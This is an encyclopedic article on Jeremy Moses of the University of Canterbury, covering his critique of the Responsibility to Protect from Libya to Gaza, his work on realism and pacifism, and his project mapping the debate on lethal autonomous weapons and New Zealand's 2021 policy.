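# Jeremy Moses, scholar of intervention and autonomous weapons at the University of Canterbury

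## Moses's career at Canterbury and the ideas the work rests on

Jeremy Moses is a scholar of international relations at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. He writes on the ethics of war and, since about 2020, on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He largely studies the debate about these weapons, examining who takes part and what they mean by words such as "control". Nobody had yet mapped that debate systematically across academic, intergovernmental, corporate and social media, according to *Marsden Fund grant supports UC study on killer robots debate*, the university's announcement of the public grant for the project. Before turning to autonomous weapons, Moses spent some fifteen years studying wars that governments had justified as rescue. That background is useful because some advocates of autonomous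 weapons also make a humanitarian case for them. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, for instance, has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

### Education and posts

Moses earned a BA with honours and a PhD at the Australian National University in Canberra. The University of Canterbury's *UC Calendar 2007*, which lists staff as of October 2006, includes both degrees, so the doctorate was awarded by then. The university's calendars and Moses's author notes do not give the thesis title or the year of the doctorate.

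By March 2006, Moses was a lecturer in international relations in Canterbury's School of Political Science and Communication, his earliest post on record. That month Enemark (2006) published *Ethics of War in a Time of Terror*, a collection of papers from a workshop at Monash University the previous June, including a chapter by Moses on Immanuel Kant and humanitarian intervention. Moses criticised an argument common in democratic peace theory, which holds that liberal democracies do not fight one another. According to this argument, Western democracies therefore have a duty to bring democracy to other states, by force where persuasion fails, and world peace will follow. Moses rejected the duty and, by Enemark's account, used the disputes over Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 to show the dangers of acting on it. Both sides can find support in *Towards Perpetual Peace* (1795), where Kant calls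 for every state to have a republican constitution but also forbids states to interfere by force in the constitution of another.

Alex Bellamy wrote the opening chapter of the same volume. He later became one of the most prolific defenders of the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that Moses spent much of the next decade criticising.

Moses was still a Lecturer on 1 January 2009, by then in a larger School of Social and Political Sciences, according to the University of Canterbury's *UC Calendar 2009* (2008). He was a Senior Lecturer in the Department of Political Science when Palgrave Macmillan published the book *Sovereignty and Responsibility* in November 2014. He was probably promoted to Associate Professor in 2020 or early 2021. The university's announcement of the grant, which came from the 2019 funding round, referred to him as "Dr Jeremy Moses" and to a colleague on the project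 as "Associate Professor Amy Fletcher". He was an Associate Professor by 28 May 2021, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Next Disarm Kōrero* (2021), a notice for an online talk about regulating autonomous weapons.

The most recent entry on the University of Canterbury's School of Language, Social & Political Sciences staff page, dated 23 January 2026, still lists Moses as an Associate Professor and adds the roles "Head of Department and Undergraduate Coordinator (S1)". S1 presumably means the first semester, which may apply to the headship as well as the coordinating role.

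### The change in stated research interests

Moses's author notes all begin with the ethics of war and intervention. What follows that phrase has changed:

- **2014:** a particular focus on the Responsibility to Protect, in the note to Moses's book.
- **May 2022:** a particular focus on realism, pacifism, humanitarianism and military technology, in NZIIA's *New Zealand and the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2022), the notice for a talk to the Christchurch branch of the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs.
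- **Undated:** the same four interests, in the same words, in a journal note by Moses.

The journals listed in the notes in 2014 were *International Politics*, the *Journal of Intervention and Statebuilding* and *Global Change, Peace and Security*. By 2022 the list also included *Review of International Studies*, *Cooperation and Conflict*, *Critical Studies on Security* and *Digital War*.

Scholars reuse author notes for years, so the notes are loose evidence of when a scholar's interests changed. The grant shows that Moses had turned to weapons well before the 2022 note. His older subject did not disappear, since "humanitarianism" is broad enough to include the Responsibility to Protect. His work on both subjects reflects an interest in how people justify force.

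### Sovereignty and humanitarian intervention

Sovereignty is supreme authority over a territory. Moses separates the power that a government actually holds (de facto sovereignty) from the right to hold it (de jure sovereignty). The publisher's description of the 2014 book uses "empirical" and "normative" for the same distinction. In Kosovo after June 1999, for example, Yugoslavia had the right but almost none of the power. A United Nations Security Council resolution reaffirmed its sovereignty over the province, while a NATO-led force kept order there and a UN mission ran the administration.

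In law, the right imposes a duty of non-intervention on everyone else. Henderson (2018), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, writes that if one takes the two principles "at their highest", other states must stand idle whatever atrocities a government commits at home. Henderson adds that states have begun to challenge this traditional view in practice.

Humanitarian intervention is the use of military force in another state with the stated aim of protecting people there. The definition applies whether or not the aim was sincere or the force protected anyone. The standard example is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. NATO bombed the country for 78 days without authorisation from the UN Security Council, saying it aimed to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians.

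That was a legal problem, since the UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation. The Centre for Independent Studies' *Just War* (2024), an essay from an Australian think tank, argues that if the Council could not agree, the letter of international law would forbid an intervention even to stop a genocide, and treats this as a reason to look beyond the law. Its author therefore prefers a Christian version of just war thinking, the tradition that sets moral conditions for going to war, over secular versions that recognise only national self-defence as a just cause. A critic can accept the legal point and still doubt the remedy, because if governments may act on their own judgment of what justice requires, the strongest governments will make most of those judgments.

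### The Responsibility to Protect

The Responsibility to Protect, or R2P, was an attempt to settle this quarrel. It holds that a state's sovereignty includes a responsibility to protect its people from mass atrocities, and that this responsibility passes to other states if the state cannot or will not meet it. The name comes from a 2001 report by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which the Canadian government had set up after Kosovo. The commissioners proposed to start from what people in danger are owed instead of asking whether outsiders have a right to intervene.

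The commission also required military action to have a just cause, meaning large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, and to be a last resort. Those intervening needed the right intention, proportional means and a reasonable prospect of success. The commissioners regarded the Security Council as the proper authority but considered what might happen if it failed to act, including recourse to the General Assembly or regional organisations.

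UN members endorsed a narrower version in 2005, in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the World Summit Outcome Document. It covers genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing (Gallagher, Lawrinson and colleagues, *The Responsibility to Protect*, 2023). The 2005 text left out the commission's tests for using force. It committed states only to being prepared to act through the Security Council, case by case, when peaceful means are inadequate and a government is manifestly failing to protect its population. It gave governments no new legal permission to use force without the Council.

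In 2009 the UN Secretary-General arranged the responsibility to protect (R2P) in three pillars: each state's duty to its own people, international help in meeting that duty, and a collective response when a state fails. Only part of the third involves force. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, for example, Kofi Annan mediated between the parties while people were still being killed, and supporters often cite the settlement as R2P working without soldiers. In Libya in 2011, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and NATO carried out an air campaign. Much of the debate is about whether R2P deserves credit for cases like Kenya and blame for cases like Libya.

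### Realism and pacifism

Realism is the school of international relations that explains politics between states chiefly by power and interest. No world government enforces agreements, so states look to their own security, and realists are wary of moral language that suits the speaker's interests. Hans Morgenthau, the German-born scholar who did much to establish the school in the United States, warned governments against mistaking their own nation's aims for universal moral law. Realists would expect states that see an advantage in a new weapons technology to resist a ban on it. According to a University of Canterbury account of the Marsden project, about thirty countries were seeking a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia, China and India were considering other positions. This fits the realist expectation fairly well but does not prove the theory, since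 governments may also disagree honestly about whether a ban would work.

Pacifism is the rejection of war, or of violence in general, as a means to political ends. Some pacifists hold that killing is always wrong. Others object to war in particular, because armies kill people who have done nothing to deserve it and because war often fails to achieve what its supporters promised. Archibald Baxter, a farmer from Otago in New Zealand's South Island, refused military service in the First World War on pacifist grounds, but the army shipped him to the front in Europe anyway. A pacifist can support much of R2P, including the mediation in Kenya, but does not accept that a duty to protect people makes bombing permissible.

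Realists treat war as a recurring fact of politics, but they need not favour any particular war, and Morgenthau publicly opposed the American war in Vietnam. They are therefore less opposed to pacifists than readers tend to assume. Both traditions give grounds for suspicion when a government describes its war as a service to humanity, realism because the description may hide an interest and pacifism because it excuses killing.

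### Autonomous weapons, human control and the CCW

Autonomous weapons, also called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) or "killer robots", pick their own targets, unlike the armed drones of the 2000s, whose pilots chose what to hit and when from a distant base. Once launched, the Israeli Harpy, a small aircraft with a warhead, circles over an area, detects the signals of an enemy radar and dives into it without a person choosing the target. The Harpy predates the current wave of artificial intelligence, which shows that autonomy and AI are separate properties, though journalists often conflate them. Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, for example, describes fully autonomous weapons as an emerging technology that uses artificial intelligence to select and shoot enemies. That description excludes the Harpy, and with it some of the evidence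 about how such weapons behave.

Human control is the disputed requirement that people keep a meaningful part in decisions to use force. Nearly everyone in the debate supports it, and they can do so because the phrase has several meanings. On a strict reading, a person must approve each attack, and specialists call this having a human "in the loop". A looser reading requires only that someone watch the system and be able to call it off. On an even looser reading, commanders exercise control beforehand by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target.

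Even the strict reading may guarantee less than it appears to. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing the two airmen aboard. The battery's crew decided to fire, so a human was in the loop, but they had very little time and had been trained to trust the system. Moses and the political scientist Geoffrey Ford, who co-wrote the later studies of military robots, discussed these "contested ideas about human control" at a public science café in Christchurch in June 2021, according to the University of Canterbury.

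Governments have argued over the same phrase in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons states consider excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its members add a protocol when they agree on a new category of weapon, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block one. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before armies had brought it into general use. Much of the work takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts, where academics also try to influence the wording. According to UNSW's *War military ethics*, a page on research at the University of New South Wales, one group of scholars brought printed copies of its draft principles on developing and using autonomous weapons to a meeting and asked for comments.

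## The critique of the Responsibility to Protect, from Libya to Gaza

The claim that sovereignty carries a responsibility to a state's own people is older than the commission that named R2P in 2001. Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, and four co-authors made it in *Sovereignty as Responsibility*, a 1996 book on conflict in Africa. They argued that a government has a right to be left alone only while it looks after its citizens, and that one unable to do so should accept help from abroad. Kofi Annan took up the theme in 1999 as UN Secretary-General, and two years later the commission called for a move from sovereignty as control to sovereignty as responsibility.

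Moses (2012) objected in *Sovereignty as irresponsibility* (*Review of International Studies*) that this covers only one of the two things scholars mean by sovereignty.

### The argument of the 2012 article

Deng's theory concerns de jure sovereignty, the right to rule. A right can be conditional, so it makes sense to say that a government forfeits it by massacring its citizens. De facto sovereignty, the power to rule, doesn't depend on such conditions, because a government that commits a massacre still has its army and often a more frightened population.

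Moses drew on three thinkers for the de facto theory of sovereignty. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), subjects agree with one another to obey a ruler, who makes no promise in return and so cannot break one. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign in 1922 as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the point at which an emergency suspends ordinary law. Morgenthau located sovereignty in the person or body that makes the final decision in a crisis. In all three accounts, the sovereign may be kind or cruel but is "irresponsible" in the literal sense of answering to nobody, because no higher authority can overturn its decision.

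The philosopher Jean Hampton read Hobbes differently, arguing that his ruler is not absolute because subjects obey only as long as the ruler protects them. Moses replied, in a note to *Sovereignty as irresponsibility*, that the relationship is one of "mutual prudence", so a ruler who provokes a rebellion has misjudged his own interests but has not broken a duty. That may be right about Hobbes, but it offers little to people too weak to rebel. Myanmar's commanders had little to fear from the Rohingya when the army drove some 700,000 of them into Bangladesh in 2017.

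Moses then turned to R2P, which requires somebody to judge whether the killing is bad enough, whether peaceful means have failed and whether to send troops. The commission had offered criteria for these judgments, and Moses focused on two that came from just war thinking.

One of the commission's criteria for intervention was right authority, which it gave to the Security Council. If the Council can enforce its decisions on a state, it holds de facto sovereignty over that state, and no higher body can hold the Council to account. R2P then moves irresponsible power from the state's government to the Council. If the Council cannot enforce its decisions, power lies with whichever governments have the aircraft and troops to do so. Moses set aside interventions without the Council's approval because most supporters of R2P regarded the Council as the most legitimate judge.

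The other criterion was a reasonable prospect of success. The commissioners accepted that this would probably rule out military action against any of the Security Council's five permanent members, however they treated their people. Russia, for example, could flatten Grozny, the Chechen capital, in the winter of 1999–2000 without fear of military intervention. The commissioners answered that being unable to intervene everywhere was no reason not to intervene anywhere. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but a weaker one to Moses's argument that writers on R2P had not reckoned with power, because the criterion exempts the most powerful states.

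Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who co-chaired the commission, and Ramesh Thakur, one of its members, were the report's principal authors. They recognised that the Council was not a neutral court. Their report sought to improve the Council rather than replace it, and asked the permanent members not to veto a rescue unless their own vital interests were at stake. In *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect (R2P)*, a letter to *International Security*, Evans and Thakur (2013) answered a different critic, the American political scientist Robert Pape. They complained that Pape was pursuing a political project rather than analysing a concept, much as Moses would later say of R2P.

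Morgenthau unintentionally supports the defenders' case. As Moses acknowledged, Morgenthau thought that the Security Council could in principle act as a sovereign over weaker states, but that this was unlikely because its five permanent members' interests differed too much. The Council may answer to nobody, but it seldom has unlimited power because any one of those five members can block it.

### Libya and the 2014 book

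Moses was still working on the article in August 2011, when Libyan rebels took Tripoli, and a note in it left open whether people would come to see the intervention in Libya as a success for R2P. Thomas Weiss, an American scholar of the UN, had already declared R2P "alive and well after Libya". Moses returned to the case in *Libya and the Politics of the Responsibility to Protect* (2013), a San Francisco conference paper, and then in a chapter of *Sovereignty and Responsibility*. The book also extends the argument to international law and proposals for a world state, neither of which, in Moses's view, removes the need for someone to make the final decision in a crisis.

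Libya shows how the two kinds of sovereignty can diverge. Protests against Muammar Gaddafi began in February 2011, his forces fired on the crowds, and the protests became an armed revolt. On 26 February the Security Council imposed sanctions and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. It also reaffirmed its commitment to Libya's sovereignty, although Gaddafi's government had by then lost control of much of the east. On 17 March, with government troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, except a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

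The resolution left open how much force would be needed to protect civilians. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO kept bombing until after rebel fighters killed him in October. Russia and others protested that the campaign had gone beyond the mandate, but they could not stop it because the authorisation had no end date and the United States, Britain and France could each veto any resolution to withdraw it.

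This fits the de facto theory well. The Council made the first decision, but the governments with aircraft over Libya made most of the later ones and could block any attempt to hold them to account. In November 2011, Brazil proposed a partial remedy called "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor how states used its mandates. Gallagher (2025), in *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect*, agrees with critics that the proposal met fierce resistance, although Gallagher otherwise defends much of R2P.

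Moses's theory of sovereignty mainly addresses who decided to intervene in Libya, not whether they decided well, so it does not show that the intervention was wrong. Gaddafi had promised to hunt his opponents house by house and show no mercy, and supporters of the bombing believe that it prevented a massacre in Benghazi. They also argue that nobody could have protected Libyan civilians for long while leaving the army that threatened them intact. Libya fell into a second civil war in 2014, which counts heavily against the intervention. But Syria, where no outside power intervened to stop the government's attacks on its people in 2011, suffered a far deadlier war.

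In the book's *Conclusion* (2014), Moses writes that the purpose was "not to venerate or endorse" a highly centralised power that can end extreme conflicts by force. He means the recognition that someone will decide in a crisis as a warning. He quotes the political theorist Nicholas Rengger, who argued that nobody can be trusted with too much power and that widening the power to make war, even for very good reasons, gives people too much of it. Schmitt drew almost the opposite lesson and wanted a strong state with wide freedom to act.

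The obvious objection is that unaccountable power is a reason to have norms. People outlaw murder because some people can kill, and they keep those laws even when a murderer escapes. Moses grants that norms have value and influence, and denies only that they can guarantee peace and security in a genuine crisis. Few defenders of R2P would claim that norms can do that, so this point alone does little to weaken the case for R2P.

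Moses's better reply is that R2P may reproduce the problem it is meant to solve. Unlike a ban on aggression, which restrains strong states, a duty to rescue people by force also gives them a reason to fight. But the 2005 agreement didn't change the law on force, and the Council had already authorised a military operation to secure aid deliveries in Somalia in 1992, before R2P existed. The objection is therefore stronger against R2P as a way of justifying war than against R2P as law.

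The argument continues over the American and Israeli attack on Iran. The Guardian Nigeria's *The responsibility to protect and war against Iran* rejects the charge that R2P laid the intellectual groundwork for the attack. The article points to R2P's narrow wording, but governments that want to justify a war can interpret that wording more loosely.

Few scholars took up Moses's argument at first. By April 2024, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, had recorded thirteen works citing the 2012 article. One was a 2016 article by the political theorist Matt Sleat, subtitled "Beyond the realist/liberal impasse". *From ISIS to ICISS* (Cunliffe 2016), which critically revisits the commission's report, also cites Moses.

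### Realism, pacifism and the prevention of atrocities

The book warns against expanding the power to make war but does not offer much of an alternative. Moses later looked for one in pacifism, which scholars of international relations usually treat as the opposite of realism.

In *Peace without perfection* (2017), Moses starts from the classical realist view that conflict is part of human nature, so political violence is always possible. This view rules out only the kind of pacifism that expects people to become peaceful. Moses argues that realists and pacifists can agree that just war theory is an illogical and dangerous attempt to make war moral. For example, a government convinced it is fighting evil will find it hard to accept a compromise that would save lives. He proposes combining parts of realism and pacifism into strategies for promoting non-violence in a world that will remain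 unstable.

Realists and pacifists still disagree about war after rejecting just war theory. A realist who thinks moral talk makes wars worse can still support fighting for the national interest. To reach pacifism, Moses needs a further premise, such as that war rarely achieves what its advocates promise. Many realists accept this about particular wars, but few accept it about all of them.

In *A Niebuhrian pacifism for an imperfect world*, Moses (2021) pursued the same question through the work of Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian and realist. Niebuhr first opposed war but gradually came to accept a pragmatic version of just war thinking. Moses asked whether pacifists can still learn from him despite that change, and found the basis for a non-absolute pacifism in his realism.

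Moses had already applied pacifism to R2P in *A pacifist ethos for the Responsibility to Protect*, which appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2019. Over the previous decade, supporters of R2P had put more emphasis on prevention and less on military intervention. Some critics objected to this shift, but Moses thought they were still treating intervention as the essence of R2P. Moses objected instead that supporters had not gone far enough, because they promoted peaceful prevention while keeping military intervention in reserve, and the threat of intervention undermined prevention. Moses concluded that only a pacifist ethos could give the protection of people a coherent basis.

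If prevention were detached from intervention, mediators, human rights monitors and aid workers would work without the possibility of bombing to back them up. There are good reasons to think this would help in some cases. A government that sees monitors as scouts for an invasion has a motive to keep them out. Rebels who hope for foreign air support may refuse a settlement, or provoke reprisals to obtain it. The World Peace Foundation's *The Pistol on the Wall* likewise argues that coercive intervention limits prevention, and adds that atrocities were in long-term decline before governments and advocates adopted an agenda for preventing them. But a threat of force can also persuade parties to negotiate, and diplomats often want one for that reason, even when they hope not to use it.

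Rwanda is the hardest case for a pacifist version of R2P. In about a hundred days in 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, often with machetes and clubs. The commander of the small UN force there asked for reinforcements, but the Security Council cut the force. Once the killing had begun, mediation could do little for people hiding from the militias, and a few thousand well-equipped soldiers might have saved many of them.

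A pacifist can reply that R2P's military option has not reliably produced those soldiers either. States can also do a lot without fighting, such as opening their borders to refugees, cutting off arms supplies and putting pressure on allies. These are serious points, but they do not remove the dilemma. If a pacifism that is not absolute permits an armed rescue in a case like Rwanda, someone must decide which other cases are like it, and the problem of the 2012 article returns. If it permits no armed rescue, some people will die whom soldiers could have saved. Moses's realism suggests that governments will make such decisions for themselves regardless of the doctrine, which may be true but gives them no guidance on what to do.

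### Gaza and the 2024 forum

In 2022 the Australian scholar Christopher Hobson published an article accusing supporters of R2P of acting as if its good aims put it beyond moral criticism. The *Journal of Intervention and Statebuilding* followed this up in 2024 with a forum titled "Is R2P worth saving?". Moses contributed a short article, "Gaza and the political and moral failure of the Responsibility to Protect".

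Moses wrote his article roughly three months into the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. By then, Israel's campaign had killed more than 20,000 Palestinians, including over 8,000 children, according to PESA Agora's *Gaza, War Crimes and the Ethics of Global Responsibility*, which summarises the article. R2P had played no meaningful part in the debate about how other states should respond. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Moses took the absence of a "clear, sustained, and powerful invocation" of R2P as proof of the doctrine's fundamental weaknesses.

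The silence is roughly what the de facto theory would predict. The United States was Israel's main arms supplier and vetoed ceasefire resolutions in the Security Council, so the government best placed to put pressure on Israel was protecting it from pressure. But the silence was not complete. The European Centre for the Responsibility to Protect called for an immediate ceasefire on 24 October 2023, and the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy organisation, points out that it, Palestinian civil society groups and former senior UN officials have called for states to implement R2P in Gaza. Moses lists early appeals by both centres among the article's references. These appeals show that the doctrine still had advocates, but not that it had much influence on powerful governments.

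The argument was not new either. In July 2014, during an earlier war in Gaza, the American writer David Rieff took part in an online symposium on whether R2P applied there. Rieff (2014) argued that the world lacked both the moral and the political consensus that R2P needed, so R2P was not a useful frame for anything.

Moses looked beyond R2P and wrote that Gaza had called international humanitarian law, human rights law and humanitarianism in general into question. This makes the article bleaker but weakens its case against R2P in particular. If every humanitarian norm failed in Gaza, the failure may have more to do with American policy and the Security Council than with the design of any one doctrine.

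The other contributors divided over what to do next. Hobson (2024), in *A World Without Alternatives*, the closing reply, sets out their positions:

- Richard Illingworth asked what the alternative was, and warned that abandoning R2P would throw away more than two decades of work.
- Jess Gifkins and Dean Cooper-Cunningham complained that Hobson had offered no new solutions.
- Sarah Teitt was more hopeful than Hobson about the direction of recent research.
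- Aidan Hehir called R2P "irredeemably flawed" and argued that its supporters had made it impossible to disprove, because they could always blame a failure on poor implementation.

Hobson sided with Hehir and Moses. Hobson replied that the appeal to two decades of work is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Hobson admitted to having no alternative ready, but named pacifism in a note as a valuable subject for research and cited Moses. Moses had more to offer on this point, since the 2017 article had at least proposed a different basis for protecting people.

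### Whether R2P is dead or failing

Gallagher's 2025 article is the fullest answer to the claim that Gaza ended R2P. It uses a definition from the political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, under which a norm is dead when violating it has become the rule and states no longer even refer to it. R2P survives by that test, because the UN General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put R2P formally on its agenda in 2021, and no state defends genocide as proper conduct. Gallagher also notes that the 1948 Genocide Convention was almost unused during the Cold War, yet South Africa invoked it against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023.

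Gallagher disputes Moses's statement that R2P "has always been a political, rather than moral, doctrine", arguing that it overlooks the moral principle on which states built their agreement in 2005. The age of that principle helps R2P less than Gallagher suggests. If the belief that states must not commit genocide existed before R2P and would outlast it, the belief's survival is poor evidence that R2P is still alive. Gallagher accepts that the principle might continue under another name.

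Gallagher does not think R2P is healthy either. Members of a British government unit set up in 2022 to prevent mass atrocities told Gallagher that they knew little about R2P or deliberately avoided the term. The last four UN special advisers on R2P each served less than three years. The United States and Britain supplied arms to Israel and Saudi Arabia during the wars in Gaza and Yemen. Illingworth's remedy, in *Gaza and the failure of atrocity prevention* (2025), is to add a duty not to contribute to atrocities abroad. A pacifist could support this duty, since a state can meet it by stopping arms shipments.

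Jarvis (2025), in *Failure through Consensus Building*, raises a more awkward problem for Moses. Jarvis studied statements in General Assembly meetings on R2P from 2009 to 2024, particularly those by Brazil and China. States increasingly agreed on the two pillars that require least of them, each state's duty to protect its own population and international help in doing so, and worked to restrict collective action. Jarvis concludes that this consensus is slowly hollowing R2P out. States still praise it, but in a form that reinforces their sovereignty and does less for the victims of atrocities.

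To some extent, governments have already separated prevention from intervention, but the result is not what Moses hoped for. He wanted to remove the military threat so that states could pursue non-violent protection more consistently, while many of the governments in Jarvis's study wanted less outside interference of any kind, which suits a government that plans to abuse its own people. A pacifist R2P would need to put pressure on such governments without force, through arms embargoes, prosecutions or asylum for those who flee. These measures also depend on the cooperation of powerful states, and during the war in Gaza the United States, the most powerful of them, was supplying Israel with weapons.

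## The Canterbury project on autonomous weapons and New Zealand's policy

Moses had been leading a research project on autonomous weapons for more than three years when the war in Gaza began. Neither the author notes nor the grant announcement includes Moses's reason for changing subject, so it can only be inferred from the publications. Moses's main publications before 2020 concern sovereignty, intervention and pacifism, and their most likely link to autonomous weapons is the humanitarian case for using force. Many other scholars came to the subject from the argument over American drone strikes.

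When NATO made that case over Kosovo in 1999, it also stressed the precision of its weapons, and it lost nobody in combat. Supporters of autonomous weapons make similar promises. Amy Fletcher, Moses's colleague on the project, said in the University of Canterbury's February 2020 announcement that supporters argue better targeting could reduce civilian casualties and machines could spare soldiers some of the danger. She added that opponents fear war will become too fast and complex for international rules to matter. Moses had spent years questioning claims that force saves lives, and the case for autonomous weapons was a new version of that claim. The first article Moses and Ford wrote together, on robot dogs, has both "humanitarianism" and "war" in its subtitle, which is consistent with this link to his earlier work.

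### The Marsden project and its team

The project's full title is "Issue Mapping and Analysing the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Debate". The Marsden Fund, New Zealand's competitive public fund for basic research, awarded it NZ$842,000 in the 2019 round for three years from 2020. Moses was principal investigator and Fletcher co-principal investigator. Fletcher had studied the politics of other new technologies, and her 2014 book *Mendel's Ark* is about using biotechnology to save or revive species.

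Geoffrey Ford brought the technical skills to the weapons project and wrote some of the text-mining tools it used. He worked as a software developer from 2000 to 2013, mainly on web technologies, before moving into political science. He builds large collections of text from the web and writes software to analyse them, and has used these methods to study how the Green Party changed the language of economic debate in New Zealand.

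Sian Troath joined the project later as a postdoctoral fellow from Flinders University in Adelaide, with Australia as her case study. According to the University of Canterbury's *Mapping LAWS project welcomes Dr Sian Troath to UC*, she planned to map the Australian debate and examine what the weapons meant for alliances. She also studied trust, including how arms manufacturers use the word in their marketing and why military personnel may hesitate to rely on a new system.

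### How issue mapping works

Issue mapping means charting who takes part in a public controversy, what they argue and how the arguments connect. It owes much to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who taught students to trace scientific disputes without first deciding who was right.

Researchers first choose the texts, which for autonomous weapons might include government statements in Geneva, academic articles, company brochures and social media posts. They sort the texts by speaker and use software to find the words that one group uses unusually often compared with another. The software can also produce a concordance, a list of every use of a word with the words around it. Researchers still have to read these lines, because a count can show that diplomats and engineers both talk about "control", but not that the diplomats mean a person approving each attack and the engineers mean a machine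 that stays within its settings.

The choice of texts limits what a map can show. Campaigners publish a great deal because they want attention, while armed forces keep many of their discussions secret. A map of the public debate may therefore make campaigners look more influential than they are.

Moses, Ford and Troath published their taxonomy of the debate as an interactive article built around a "tangled tree". This is a diagram like a family tree, except that one item can have several unrelated parents. The format suits the debate because a question can be both legal and ethical, such as who should answer for it when a machine unlawfully kills a civilian.

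The University of Canterbury's *Visualizing the Lethal Autonomous Weapons or 'Killer Robots' Debate* (2023) lists ethical, legal, strategic, geopolitical and cultural issues that the team found. Those five headings would fit almost any new weapon, so the taxonomy is mostly useful for the themes beneath them and the links between them. The university also took the range of issues as a sign that autonomous weapons will transform warfare. A map of the debate can show how many participants expect that transformation, but it can't establish that it will happen.

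The project also produced two academic articles by Moses and Ford, a website, news articles and public talks. In June 2021, according to the University of Canterbury, Moses gave one of the talks alongside Edwina Hughes, who coordinates New Zealand's branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

In 2023 the team organised a workshop on experts and expertise in the debate over emerging weapons, scheduled for 31 August to 1 September. The University of Canterbury announced that the keynote speaker would be Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that investigates technology companies. Expertise is political in this debate because engineers, lawyers, soldiers and campaigners all claim some, and governments decide whose advice to take. The mapping seems to have continued past its original three years, since the university still described it as under way in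 December 2023.

### Why New Zealand held back in 2021

In August 2021 Phil Twyford, New Zealand's Minister of Disarmament and Arms Control, hosted a meeting at parliament on autonomous weapons and human control. Twyford warned of warfare "delegated to machines" and cited a survey that found widespread public opposition to the use of such weapons. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch thought New Zealand's leadership could be "a total catalyst for action". But New Zealand had not joined the thirty states that had formally called for a ban. Moses, Ford and Troath (2021) set out to explain why in *New Zealand could take a global lead in controlling the development*.

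Their first obstacle was New Zealand's military partners. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in robotics, artificial intelligence and autonomy, partly so that their forces could coordinate better on the battlefield. If New Zealand led a movement to ban autonomous weapons, its partners might leave its forces out of exercises that used them. New Zealand was also under pressure to take a firmer line on China, which made its foreign and defence ministries less likely to risk a quarrel with its partners.

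The second obstacle was money. New Zealand companies and universities work on computer vision, robotics and swarm intelligence, which all have civilian uses but could also be used in weapons abroad. Rocket Lab, an American-owned company that launches US military payloads from New Zealand, had already been the subject of a similar dispute.

Some campaigners against autonomous weapons hoped for another "anti-nuclear moment". In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American warship because the US Navy would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand the following year, and in 1987 parliament wrote the nuclear ban into law. This shows that a New Zealand government can defy its most powerful partner when voters care enough, though the partner may retaliate. Moses and his colleagues thought the comparison was premature because they saw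 little sign that public opinion would move the government.

They suggested some practical steps. The government could find out what relevant research New Zealand's universities and companies were doing, and which autonomous systems Australia and the United States were likely to deploy. It could talk to both groups more openly. It could also pass a domestic law without waiting for a treaty, as Hughes had proposed in a petition, although this would meet the same political and economic resistance.

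Moses and colleagues inferred the two obstacles from New Zealand's interests and did not quote an official who confirmed them. Twyford came close to confirming them a few months later.

### The policy of November 2021

On 16 November a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, agreed to advocate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the Cabinet minute of the decision, records that New Zealand would seek to prohibit those that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal or ethical requirements, and to require sufficient human control or oversight of the rest. The ministers noted that close military partners were pursuing autonomous weapons. They wanted rules for these weapons partly "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits".

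Inside Government reported that when Twyford announced the policy, he presented it as compatible with "maintaining interoperability with key defence partners" and with the freedom of New Zealand's technology sector to develop peaceful AI. Moses and colleagues had correctly identified these as the two interests the policy would have to accommodate, though they had underestimated how soon the government would commit to binding rules.

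The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the decision in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* but objected that the government had not proposed to prohibit weapons that target people, had not promised any domestic law, and had agreed to support non-binding measures in the meantime. The campaign feared that states pursuing the weapons would use such measures to delay a treaty. Of these gaps, the missing domestic law fits Moses's account best, since such a law would have bound New Zealand's own companies straight away.

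Moses evidently did not think the new policy had settled the matter. In the May 2022 talk, according to NZIIA, he still listed the alliance with Australia and the wish not to hold back domestic research as "roadblocks" to New Zealand's leadership. Leading a campaign for a treaty is harder for a government than supporting one that does not yet exist, because the government must press its partners to accept limits they don't want.

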